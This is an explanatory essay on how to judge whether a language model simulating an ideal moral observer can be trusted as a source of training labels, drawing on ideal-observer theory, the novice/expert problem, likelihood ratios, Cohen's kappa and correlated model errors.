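# How to Tell Whether a Simulated Ideal Moral Judge Can Be Trusted When There Is No Answer Key

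## What a simulated ideal moral judge is and why its verdicts cannot simply be marked

A simulated ideal moral judge is a language model that answers moral questions as someone would who knows the relevant facts, has no stake in the outcome and thinks calmly. No such person exists, but philosophers since the eighteenth century have used imaginary judges like this to explain what makes a moral judgment correct. The idea now has a practical use, because developers can collect a language model's moral verdicts in bulk and use them to train or grade other models.

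Whether they should do so depends on whether the verdicts are any good, which is hard to find out. A teacher can mark an arithmetic test against an answer key because the correct answers don't depend on the pupil. Contested moral questions have no such key, though easy ones arguably do (almost everyone agrees that torturing a stranger for fun is wrong). But nobody needs an ideal judge for the easy questions, and getting them right is little evidence that a judge will get the hard ones right.

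The imagined judge is an *idealized rater*, and a language model that tries to give that judge's verdicts is a *simulated idealized rater*. An *idealization* is one specification of what makes the judge ideal: what it knows, what it wants, how much time it has and how it reflects. A rater is *reliable* if its verdicts are right more often than those of the humans it would replace or advise, on whatever account of moral rightness one assumes.

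### How verdicts become labels

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then shape its behavior with judgments about its answers. Often, the model writes two answers to the same question and a rater picks the better one. That choice is a verdict, and it becomes a label when a developer records it as data for training or grading another model.

A large collection of labels trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers A is

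P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The developer then has the original model write new answers, the reward model scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Nothing in this procedure checks whether a label is right. Random errors tend to cancel out across many labels, but errors that raters make consistently carry into the scores, and from there into conversations no rater saw. Grading a finished model by how often its choices match the labels doesn't catch these errors either. A model that agrees with the raters nine times in ten scores 90%, even on questions where the raters were wrong.

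Human raters have traditionally supplied the labels. To replace them with a simulated ideal judge, the developer gives a language model the question, the two answers and a description of the judge. For example, the developer might ask the model to decide as a person would if they knew every relevant fact, had nothing to gain, could vividly imagine the position of everyone affected and had a month to reflect. The model returns a verdict with reasons, and the developer uses the verdict as the label in place of a human's choice.

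### Firth's ideal observer

The best-known specification of such a judge comes from the American philosopher Roderick Firth, who published it in 1952. Firth's "ideal observer" meets six conditions, which Giubilini and Savulescu list in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017):

1. It is omniscient about non-ethical facts. It knows what happened, what each option would lead to and what everyone involved feels. Firth did not include moral facts, because a judge who is ideal by virtue of already knowing the moral answers explains nothing.
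2. It is omnipercipient, meaning that it can visualize, imagine and use all of this information at once. A person can know how many people a disease kills each year without picturing a single patient. The ideal observer has no such gap.
3. It is disinterested. Firth's phrase was "entirely lacking in particular interests", so it has no child, country or career to protect.
4. It is dispassionate, which Firth took to the extreme of feeling no emotions at all.
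5. It is consistent, and does not react one way today and another way tomorrow to the same case.
6. It is normal in all other respects.

Each trait corrects a common human failing. Kawall (2013) explains that people go wrong in moral judgment because they believe false things, lack information, favor themselves or contradict themselves, and that theorists describe an observer without those flaws. Giubilini and Savulescu give examples of such failings. Outbreaks of plague in India and Zaire in the 1990s led to military quarantines. HIV, tuberculosis and malaria caused more illness and death but did not lead to quarantines, because slow and familiar diseases fail to alarm people. Racist intuitions distort the judgments even of committed egalitarians. A shopper who cares about animals may still pick eggs by the picture on the box, because finding out how the hens lived takes more time than people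 spend choosing groceries. A human rater with a long queue of answers to compare is also short of time, which is the reason to want a better-placed rater.

Firth's list has drawn objections from the start. A being without emotions or attachments sounds more indifferent than wise, and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), critics such as Richard Brandt and Margaret Urban Walker found it implausible that anyone should trust its moral judgments, let alone define morality by them. One could add compassion and practical wisdom to the list, but the more such qualities it includes, the less useful it becomes, because people who are not wise do not know what a perfectly wise observer would choose. Defining the observer as one who always judges properly does not help them find out. Instructions for a simulated rater have the same problem. "Judge as a perfectly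 wise person would" leaves the model to interpret "wise" by whatever its training associated with the word.

Giubilini and Savulescu avoided part of this problem in their own proposal. They imagined software that would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, like Firth's ideal observer, but would take its moral principles from the user. Its advice would be conditional, such as "if you care about relieving animal suffering, go to this restaurant." Much of that can be checked by finding out whether the restaurant serves intensively farmed meat. A rater whose labels train a model for millions of users cannot rely on one user's principles. It has to judge which answer is better without that condition, so checking the facts no longer settles whether its verdict is right.

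### Does the ideal judge make the verdict right?

An ideal observer's disapproval might be what makes an act wrong, or the act might be wrong anyway and the observer well placed to notice. Jason Kawall's *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) defends theories that take the first, constitutive reading, on which actions are right because an ideal observer would approve of them and for no deeper reason. On the second, evidential reading, rightness does not depend on the observer, whose reaction is only good evidence of it. Taliaferro's *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* (2005) records the objection that it seems perfectly coherent to say an ideal observer got something wrong. Defenders of the constitutive reading have to explain away this apparent coherence, while defenders of the evidential reading can accept it.

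David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) challenges the constitutive reading, on which the judge's reaction creates the moral fact. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) reconstructs his argument, which compares the judge to a watch. People who want to know the time have good reason to charge a watch's battery and clean its mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a better watch tracks it more closely. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, no reading could be mistaken, and accuracy would be no reason to charge the battery. Similarly, the natural reason to give a moral judge full information is that an informed judge is more likely to be right, but that reason belongs to the evidential reading. Defenders of the constitutive reading need a different one. Without it, Enoch argued, the idealization looks ad hoc, added because actual people's reactions give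 answers that theorists cannot accept.

Enoch considered the reply that an idealized theory might fit our firm convictions better, but many theories could be built to do that. Another reply was that such a theory might reflect how people actually justify moral claims, since everyone discounts the opinion of a person who does not know the facts. Enoch responded that people do this because they assume, perhaps falsely, that informed judges are better at detecting something independent of the judges. His argument does not apply to a theorist who openly sets out to reform ordinary moral thought rather than describe it.

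Sobel thought Enoch had missed the most obvious rationale for idealizing. In a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best, the tester has the person cleanse their palate between flavors, varies the order, and makes sure no toothpaste lingers from the morning. These precautions ensure that the person reacts to the ice cream as it is, and they don't presuppose a right answer independent of the person's reactions. Sobel argued that, in the same way, a desire based on false beliefs is in a sense not for the real option, and information corrects this. So an idealization can aim at accuracy about facts while the person's reaction still settles what is valuable.

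This reply is good but limited. Sobel argued for it only for well-being, or what is good for a person, and not for moral rightness. It also covers only part of Firth's list. Accuracy about the option is a reason to want a judge with information and vivid imagination, but not an obvious reason to want one without interests or emotions, and impartiality is what most people have in mind when they ask for an ideal *moral* judge. Enoch was not persuaded and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

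*A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* defends impartiality on the constitutive reading. In it, Ben-Moshe builds on Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", the imagined bystander whose approval people seek when they find that real bystanders are ignorant or biased. Ben-Moshe gives the example of a child whose mother praises a drawing. The praise stops satisfying the child if his brother drew the picture, because his mother is mistaken about who drew it. Later, her praise may not satisfy him even when the drawing is his own, because she is his mother and so may be biased. On this account, the demand for an informed and impartial judge grows out of the ordinary practice of approval and is not added just to fix the theory. Ben-Moshe grants that the argument does not rule out the evidential alternative.

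We can test a simulated rater without settling this dispute, but what the test must show depends on the reading. On the evidential reading, it has to bear on whether the verdicts track something outside the judge, so even a flawless simulation of Firth's observer might fail. On the constitutive reading, once the right idealization is fixed, the only open question is whether that judge would really have reacted this way. The readings also differ on what it means if well-informed people reject a verdict. On the evidential reading, their rejection is further evidence about whatever the verdicts are meant to track. On the constitutive reading, it counts only so far as those people resemble the ideal judge closely enough to show how it would react.

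### Two ways to fail

A simulated rater can go wrong because the idealization describes the wrong judge. Ben-Moshe's discussion of slaveholding societies illustrates this. A spectator in such a society might know the facts and weigh interests fairly, but consider only the slaveholders' interests. A model that simulated this spectator perfectly would therefore give monstrous verdicts. Ben-Moshe's remedy is a universal spectator who considers all people affected by an act. That deals with slavery but leaves the status of animals unspecified. Taliaferro's version, an observer with a feeling for the points of view of "all involved parties", leaves open who counts as a party. Every idealization involves such choices, often in a single noun, and differently specified judges may disagree because of them.

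The model may also simulate the right judge badly. No language model is omniscient, so it has to predict how an omniscient judge would react, and some philosophers doubt that this is possible even in principle. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argued that people cannot begin to anticipate such an observer's reactions. Kawall replied in 2006 that prediction does not require sharing a point of view. A person can learn to predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. Kawall argued that informed people of good character can likewise reliably anticipate an ideal observer in most ordinary cases, and can study moral exemplars such as Dorothy Day, who founded houses of hospitality for the poor in the Great Depression. It is enough for these people to be reliable, even if they are not certain and do not know that they are reliable.

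That may be a sound defense of the philosophical theory, but it doesn't help a developer much. Kawall shows that a reliable predictor of the ideal observer could have moral knowledge without being able to prove its reliability, but the developer wants to know whether a particular predictor is reliable.

*Justice After Identity* (2026), a paper on how language models reason about justice, describes several mechanisms that could make a model's output sound impartial. The model might reproduce the dominant norms of educated, English-language institutions such as universities, courts and newspapers. Or developers might have rewarded it, after its initial training, for language about fairness, inclusion and avoiding harm. The paper concludes that surface language cannot distinguish these cases from a model that applies an impartial principle. One check it proposes is to change the demographic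 identity of the decision-maker and see whether the verdict changes, since an impartial principle should give much the same answer whoever applies it. A change is a bad sign, but a stable verdict is harder to interpret, because a model can repeat a convention just as consistently for every identity.

Language models also struggle with Firth's fifth condition. They can give different verdicts, with different reasons, when the same dilemma is posed twice, as Kim and Ahn (2026) observe in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*. Their system closely resembles a simulated idealized rater, though they built it to advise people rather than to produce labels. It takes a dilemma through a 20-step procedure in which several language models propose principles, raise counterarguments and weigh the considerations on each side. Kim and Ahn compared four versions of the system, with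 500 runs of each, and found that spreading the reasoning over several models was associated with higher scores for justification and alignment with norms. But there was no answer key, and the system's own models did the scoring without human ethicists, so the scores measure how highly models like those that wrote the advice rate it. Kim and Ahn acknowledge that the results do not establish normative validity.

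The two failures can look identical, because both can produce a fluent verdict with respectable reasons, but they need different repairs. A developer who has described the wrong judge needs a new description, because a stronger model will only simulate the wrong judge better.

### A disputed verdict

Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to buy factory-farmed meat when other food is affordable and nearby. Answer A says it is wrong, and answer B says it isn't. A simulated idealized rater prefers A, explaining that the animals suffer a great deal for a modest gain in taste and convenience. Most human raters prefer B.

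The choice of rater affects what a model learns from the labels. If 70 of every 100 human labels favor B, a reward model that fits them exactly will score B about 0.85 points higher than A, the natural logarithm of 70/30. If the simulated rater replaces the humans and picks A every time, the reward model will score A higher, by a margin that keeps growing until the developer stops training or some other constraint limits it. A model that used to tell people their shopping was permissible will then start telling them it is wrong.

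The rater may be correcting the humans, who perhaps know little about how the animals live and may have spent less than a minute on the question. Most of them probably eat meat, which gives them a stake in the answer. Firth's conditions remove these defects, and if removing them changes the verdict, that change is what the developer was hoping for.

Or the rater may be mistaken. It may be repeating a view common in the academic writing it learned from, or applying a habit of condemning harm that its developers rewarded in other settings. It may overestimate how much one purchase changes the number of animals on farms. It may also miss what a family meal means to the people who cook it, which an observer without attachments might be especially unsuited to judge. And the wording of the idealization may have decided the question in advance by counting animals among the parties or leaving them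 out.

Evidence that models and people differ does not help to choose between these accounts. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave many models a survey based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into types such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models' answers differed from those of a nationally representative human sample, and they differed more as the models became more capable. This growing difference could mean that more capable models correct human errors or that they drift away from human values, and which interpretation readers choose will depend on whether they already trust the models.

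If the developer marks the rater against the human majority, any correction of the majority will count as an error. Marking the humans against the rater assumes that the rater is right, which is what the developer wants to find out. The developer can check some of the facts, such as conditions on farms and the effect of one purchase on production, but people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how much a chicken's suffering matters. The developer also cannot simply hand the question to a moral expert, because it takes some expertise to recognize one.

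Without an answer key, a developer has to rely on indirect evidence, which four tests might supply. The developer can put the same question to several simulated ideal judges with different specifications and see whether they agree. The developer can also argue against a verdict, both well and badly, and see whether it changes only when it should. A third test is to have the judge consider past controversies using only the information available at the time, then compare its verdicts with the moral judgments that were later vindicated. Finally, the developer can ask people who have had the time and information to consider the question properly whether they endorse the judge's verdict.

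## Why moral experts are hard to recognize from outside

A developer deciding whether to trust a simulated rater faces an old problem. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its modern form, in which a novice must decide whom to believe when two supposed experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject solid enough to judge between them and no time to become an expert.

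The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind. Goldman thought this too pessimistic. He compared the novice to a juror who did not see the crime and has to choose between two eyewitnesses. The juror can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is without knowing who committed the crime. A developer who wanted a similar eye test for moral judges would need an answer key, just as an optician needs to know which letters are on the chart.

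### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice might have about rival experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" who assess expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Each of these except interests and biases closely resembles one of the four tests of a simulated rater.

Arguments correspond to stability under counterargument. A novice often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or whether they support the conclusion, but can still watch a debate. Goldman took it as some sign of greater expertise when one expert answers all the other's evidence and the other never manages an answer. The novice infers only that the better performer probably knows more, without seeing why the conclusion is true. Goldman warned against relying on quick and smooth replies, because skilled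 debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing the subject.

Agreement among other experts corresponds to agreement among differently specified ideal judges. It is evidence only if the experts could have disagreed. Goldman proved that a follower who just copies a leader adds no evidence beyond the leader's own opinion.

Appraisal by meta-experts corresponds to endorsement by informed humans. For human experts, it mostly means credentials. A medical degree shows that established doctors found the graduate's methods and basic beliefs sound. A doctorate in ethics shows much less about whether its holder's moral verdicts are right, because examiners award doctorates to people who reach opposite conclusions.

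The backtest on past moral controversies is a kind of track record, and Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. A person who could never have predicted an eclipse can see one when it comes, and can see that a repaired car runs. He added that many experts choose from a vast number of possible answers. A doctor who picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed. But moral raters usually choose between two answers, so they would be right half the time by tossing a coin, and it takes a long record to rule out luck.

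None of the four tests is specifically for interests and biases, although a novice can often find out about them easily. Goldman cited an analysis of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A language model's developer earns more when users like its answers, and training can bias the model's verdicts toward that interest. Goldman considered a bias shared by a whole field more serious than one person's financial interest, because novices have trouble noticing it and it also makes the field's agreement and appraisals weaker evidence. Models that learned from much the same text may share biases in this way, so a suspicion of bias is a reason to discount the results of all four tests.

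### The credentials problem

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that people who look for a *moral* expert are in a worse position than Goldman's novice. His argument, which he calls the credentials problem, does not depend on whether moral experts exist. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A moral expert is someone who reliably gives correct and well-justified moral advice.
2. To recognize a moral expert, a person has to be able to tell whether the advice is correct in complex moral situations.
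3. People who are not moral experts know too little to tell.
4. People who are moral experts can tell, but do not need anyone else's expertise.
5. So nobody who needs a moral expert can recognize one.

Cholbi thought this definition of an expert was too broad, because it would include someone who reaches the right conclusions but does not care about them. He considered adding that experts must be moved by their own advice, but found that this does not give outsiders a usable criterion either, because people also act sincerely on mistaken moral views. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018), he later argued that moral expertise consists at least partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If so, outsiders have an even harder task, because they would need to know which theory is correct to check whether someone else knows it.

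The claim that moral experts never need advice is doubtful. In *In defense of moral testimony*, Sliwa (2012) points out that people often ask for moral advice because they suspect they are biased, not because they lack skill. In one of her cases, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the groom's parents, who are richer, to pay more than the bride's, which would save the couple money. An excellent judge of fairness would have the same reason to ask a friend. Sliwa also argues that people are good at different moral distinctions. Someone who grew up with many siblings may have a keen sense of fairness but still benefit from asking a female friend whether a remark was sexist.

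Expertise comes in degrees and kinds, so some people may know enough to recognize a better moral judge than themselves. But there may be few such people. A weak chess player can recognize a strong one by losing to them, but a moral disagreement has no comparable result to show who the better judge is.

The other doubtful claim is that recognizing an expert requires checking the advice. Goldman's five kinds of evidence are meant to make that unnecessary, just as the juror can assess a witness without solving the crime. But they work only if we have reason to think that people who score well on them also tend to be right. We have that reason for eyewitnesses, because experience shows that people with good eyesight are usually accurate when someone checks what they saw.

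### No weather to check the forecast against

People who know no meteorology can assess a weather forecaster, because everyone can see whether it rained. Sarah McGrath argued that there is "no analogous way to calibrate" someone's moral judgment. To count how often a candidate answers controversial moral questions correctly, a scorer has to decide which answers are correct, and can do so only through their own moral reasoning. The score then measures how often the candidate agrees with the scorer. Two developers who disagree about factory farming could grade the same ten raters on that subject and rank them in opposite orders.

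Sliwa replies that the demand for an independent check is too strong. People don't choose a doctor by asking how to cure cancer and checking the answer. If anyone could look up who was right about a controversial question, it would not be controversial. People also reasonably trust other people's eyesight and mathematics, though they can't check the eyesight without relying on their own senses, or the mathematics without relying on someone's mathematical reasoning. And if the lack of an independent check counts against trusting someone else's moral judgment, it counts equally against trusting one's own.

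Her last point matters for a developer because nobody has checked the human raters against an answer key either. The lack of one is therefore no reason to prefer them to a simulated rater. The developer needs evidence about which of the two is right more often.

The comparison with mathematics is less helpful. If two people add up the same column of figures and get different totals, they can go through it line by line until one of them finds the mistake. But two people who disagree about how much a chicken's suffering matters can go through their reasons just as carefully and both find nothing to correct. People's judgments don't converge on contested moral questions, so it is harder to do without an independent check there.

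Sliwa recognizes this limit. In her example, Eleanor has begun to wonder whether it is wrong to eat meat and simply accepts the answer of a friend she knows to be generally reliable. Sliwa thinks this is a mistake, because other friends, just as thoughtful and trustworthy, would have told Eleanor the opposite. She compares it to owning a painting that some distinguished experts call a genuine Monet and others call a fake. The owner can't settle the matter by picking one of the experts. In Sliwa's view the problem is controversy, not anything special about morality, but that hardly helps a developer who wants an ideal judge precisely for the controversial questions. Her defense supports asking a simulated rater about the wedding, but supports asking about factory farming only if something shows that this rater is better placed to answer than others who would say the opposite.

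### Judging by preparation, results or explanations

A judge's preparation might be one outward sign of moral expertise. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, observes that people who face an important moral decision often put it off while they gather facts, think about similar cases, ask themselves whether they are biased and talk to people they respect. They do this because they expect to judge better later. Lohmar then imagines giving an average person further advantages one at a time: some of the best hours of every week to think about the question, then access to what others have written about it and the skill to assess their arguments, and finally objections from equally well-prepared colleagues. Each step seems to make the person more likely to get the question right, and by the end they are in the position of a moral philosopher. Lohmar allows that moral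 philosophers may have biases of their own, but thinks these are unlikely to cancel all the gains.

Lohmar's argument gives a reason to trust a judge without checking any of the judge's answers. The judge it describes is close to an idealized rater, so the argument supports choosing a well-prepared judge as the idealization. It gives less reason to trust a simulation of that judge, because telling a language model to answer as someone would after a month of reflection does not put it through that reflection.

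Lohmar also points out that if most people judged moral questions much worse than chance, someone could be far more reliable than they are and still be wrong more often than right. He thinks people in fact do somewhat better than chance. Similarly, a rater that outperforms the humans it would replace may still not be reliable. Its better performance is a good reason to prefer its labels to theirs, but not yet a reason to believe any particular verdict.

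Amber Riaz proposes that moral advice can be checked by what happens to the people who take it, much as a forecast can be checked against the weather. Suppose several families in a close-knit village follow the same neighbor's advice about their quarrels, and their lives go noticeably better though nothing else important changes. Given ordinary background knowledge about people, this suggests that the advice was right. If it keeps happening, the best explanation is that the neighbor has moral knowledge. The villagers need some moral reasoning to draw this conclusion, but Riaz thinks it is so elementary that they could manage it and still need the neighbor's advice. That would answer the credentials problem, because people who need a moral expert could then recognize one.

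The developer of a widely used model could in principle collect much better feedback than a village. It could rule out many coincidences by giving different advice to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing how they fare. But such a study would mainly show whether the advice was good for the people who took it, and Riaz grants that what is morally right often differs from what is good for the person doing it. A user who gives up cheap chicken may enjoy dinner less, and user surveys wouldn't measure the benefit to animals. If the developer went by users' satisfaction alone, it might choose the rater that told everyone their habits were fine. Feedback is therefore more promising for questions about getting along with relatives and colleagues than for questions about who counts morally or about sacrifices for strangers.

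Julia Driver suggests that people can recognize a moral expert as they recognize an expert on art, by how convincing they find the expert's explanations. An art critic can point out how the light in a painting leads the eye to one face, and a visitor who had missed it will then see it. A good moral explanation can likewise draw attention to someone whose interests the listener had overlooked. But a listener who now sees the reason no longer needs to take the expert's word on that question. Convincing explanations justify trust on other questions only if they generally accompany correct verdicts. This is doubtful with language models, because they can write persuasively for either side. A developer can ask the same model to argue that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong and then that it isn't, and may find both arguments convincing.

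### Using the evidence takes expertise too

Martin Hoffmann examined whether philosophers' criteria for recognizing scientific experts could also identify moral experts, and found none of them suitable. He saw no conflict between this finding and the role moral experts play on ethics committees, because they can perform other tasks there. For instance, a committee member can clarify an argument without anyone having to certify that the member's own verdicts are right. This reasoning does not apply to a rater whose verdicts become labels, because the label leaves out the rater's explanation.

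In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) doubts that novices can use Goldman's criteria even in the sciences. Levy agrees that the criteria pick out features of good experts, but argues that applying them takes expertise in the cases where people most need them. In a debate about climate change, a well-prepared spokesman for industry will outshine a genuine scientist who is not also a skilled debater. Agreement among scientists is weak evidence if they merely follow one another, but all scientists rely on one another to some degree, and only someone who knows the field can say how much is too much. Credentials do not settle persistent disputes, because both sides have them. The climate skeptics, for example, had support from Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

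Track records have the same problem. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Levy also describes the dispute over how the 2008 recession affected mortality. One study attributes at least 10,000 extra suicides to it, and another more than 250,000 extra deaths from cancer, but there is also evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. If experts can't agree on a past death toll, a novice can hardly use it to score their predictions. With moral track records, people also disagree about which outcomes count as successes.

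Levy concludes that people use the criteria to extend trust they already have to new sources. How well they extend it depends on whether they trusted the right people to begin with. In the slaveholding societies Ben-Moshe discusses, for example, well-informed slaveholders might have endorsed a rater that ignored the people they enslaved, and taken their own endorsement as confirmation that it was trustworthy.

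Unlike Levy's novices, who can only watch experts argue, a developer can run experiments. It can put the same question to a rater a thousand times, argue each side in turn, find out which models share training data, and deliberately build bad raters to test. These experiments can show how easily a bad rater passes a given test, which heavily affects the test's value, though they do not reveal which moral verdicts are right.

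### The likelihood ratio

Hoffmann and Levy ask whether evidence of this kind can identify an expert. A test that falls short of that may still be worth running, if passing it makes a rater's reliability more probable. The likelihood ratio measures how much more:

likelihood ratio = P(pass, if the rater is reliable) / P(pass, if the rater is not reliable)

Goldman used the same kind of ratio to weigh a single expert's opinion, dividing the probability that the expert would believe a claim if it were true by the probability that they would believe it if it were false.

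The ratio works on odds. If a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a rater is reliable, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

odds after a pass = odds before × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose a developer has 100 raters, 20 of whom are reliable, but doesn't know which. The table shows what the developer would learn from each of four invented tests.

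| Test | Reliable raters that pass | Unreliable raters that pass | Likelihood ratio | Share of passing raters that are reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-hour examination | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 1 | 20% |
| Short quiz | 18 of 20 | 36 of 80 | 2 | 33% |
| Discriminating test | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 9 | 69% |
| Misleading test | 10 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 0.67 | 14% |

A test's difficulty matters only if unreliable raters fail it more often than reliable ones. Reliable and unreliable raters fail the ten-hour examination equally often, so a rater that passes is no more likely to be reliable than one picked at random, even though the 90% failure rate makes the examination look impressive. The short quiz is more useful, despite being far easier.

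In the misleading test, unreliable raters do better than reliable ones, so passing is a reason to trust a rater less. This could happen if a developer graded raters by how often they agreed with the human majority on questions where the majority was wrong. A rater that repeated common opinion would pass more often than one that got the answers right.

The short quiz is also better at identifying raters to reject than raters to trust. Only 2 of the 46 raters that fail it are reliable, so failing lowers the chance that a rater is reliable from 20% to about 4%. Passing raises that chance only to 33%.

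Levy objects to judging experts by debate because trained advocates win at least as often as people who know the subject. In effect, the likelihood ratio of winning is close to 1, so a win is little evidence of expertise. Driver's proposal faces the same question, because convincing explanations are evidence of good moral judgment only to the extent that bad judges produce them less often.

The probabilities in the table are invented, and a developer would have to estimate real ones. The developer can't measure how often reliable raters pass, because it has no raters known to be reliable. But that probability is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1 divided by the probability that an unreliable rater passes. The developer can estimate how often unreliable raters pass by building *known-bad raters*, each with a deliberate flaw, such as siding with whoever spoke last. If four out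 of five of them pass a test, and they are typical of unreliable raters, the likelihood ratio is at most 1.25. A pass would then raise a 20% chance of reliability to no more than 24%. This estimate depends on which flaws the developer chooses, because a test that catches every rater with a crude flaw may still pass one with a subtle flaw.

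## Agreement among differently specified ideal judges

If several careful people consider a hard question separately and reach the same verdict, that is usually a reason to believe it. A developer can easily try the same thing with simulated judges, because adding a judge only requires writing another description. How strongly their agreement supports the verdict depends on how often unreliable judges would agree too.

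### Running the test

The developer first writes several idealizations that differ in substance. One might be Firth's informed, impartial and unemotional observer. Another might be an ordinary person who has had a thousand years to read, travel and reconsider. A third might be a panel of people from many cultures who talk until they all accept a verdict. All three are plausible pictures of a good moral judge, but they could easily disagree about factory-farmed meat. The ordinary person may still care most about family meals, which mean nothing to Firth's observer, and the panel may settle for whatever verdict its members object to least.

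The developer then chooses contested questions before seeing any verdicts, and puts each question to each idealization on several language models. Every question goes into a new conversation so that no verdict can influence another. Three idealizations on four models make twelve raters. The developer also repeats each question unchanged, because a rater that often contradicts itself will disagree with others through inconsistency alone.

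The most important comparisons are between different idealizations on the same model and between the same idealization on different models. If the three idealizations agree 95% of the time on one model, but a single idealization gives the same verdict only 75% of the time across models, then the choice of model affects the verdict more than the description of the judge does. The developer can also add a deliberately bad judge, such as one who counts only the interests of people who profit from an act. If this judge agrees with the others as often as they agree among themselves, the descriptions probably aren't affecting the model's verdicts.

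Raw percentages exaggerate agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other, so researchers correct for chance. The usual measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa. In this invented example, two raters judge 100 acts:

| | Reflective person: wrong | Reflective person: permissible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial observer: wrong | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Impartial observer: permissible | 10 | 20 | 30 |
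| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The raters agree on 60 + 20 = 80 acts. If each had kept its 70 "wrong" and 30 "permissible" verdicts but handed them out at random, both would have said "wrong" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and "permissible" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. They would have agreed on 58% of the acts by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually fill:

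kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. If each rater had called 90 of the 100 acts wrong and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would have been −0.11, because random answers at those rates would agree on 82 acts on average. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to larger groups of raters.

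These measures correct only for agreement that random answers would produce. If two runs of the same model make the same mistake on every question, their kappa is 1.

### Why a copy adds no evidence

Goldman asks the reader to imagine a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers make the guru's opinion no more credible, just as a rumor becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it. His proof uses the likelihood ratio. Let H be the claim that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong, X the event that a first rater says so, and Y the event that a second rater says so too. The first rater's verdict alone has the ratio

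P(X | H) / P(X | not H)

where the bar means "given". For both verdicts together, the rules of probability give

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The second bracket contains everything the second rater adds. A blind follower says yes whenever the first rater does, so both probabilities in that bracket are 1, and so is their ratio. The bracket also equals 1 if the second rater sides with the first 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false, since 0.8/0.8 is 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A second opinion adds evidence only if it is more likely to match the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

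Suppose the first rater says yes with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. A second, equally good rater is *conditionally independent* of the first if, once we know whether the claim is true, the first rater's verdict doesn't help predict the second's. When the first rater says yes, a near-copy also says yes with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.85 if it is false. The last column assumes that the developer initially thought the claim was equally likely to be true or false.

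| Verdicts | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One rater says yes | 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.67 | 73% |
| An independent second rater also says yes | 2.67 × 2.67 = 7.1 | 88% |
| A near-copy also says yes | 2.67 × (0.95 / 0.85) = 2.98 | 75% |

The near-copy agrees far more often than the independent rater would, but its agreement is much weaker evidence that the judge can be trusted. A developer who looked only at kappa would prefer the near-copy.

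Goldman describes two ways a second person's agreement can count as further evidence. The second person may reach the same conclusion independently, as when two witnesses see a crime from different windows. Or the second person may start from the first one's reasons but look for objections the first one missed, and agree only after answering them. In both cases the second person could have caught the first one's mistake. Larger numbers don't ensure this, and a small group of independent experts can outweigh a large group that thinks alike. Goldman's example is that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

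### How similar language models' mistakes are

Simulated judges have little independence from one another. Three ideal judges simulated by one model share everything the model learned and differ only by a paragraph of instructions. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same public text, and their developers have tuned them toward similar ideas of a good answer. Some developers also train their models on the output of other companies' models.

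Researchers can measure the resulting similarity where an answer key exists. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A developer who picks the most accurate models available to simulate ideal judges is therefore also picking models that tend to make the same mistakes.

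Some of this similarity arises because certain questions have a tempting wrong answer that independent people would also choose. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models with humans on forecasting. Over 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations among human forecasters typically fall between 0.1 and 0.3. Tempting wrong answers are therefore unlikely to explain all of the similarity between models.

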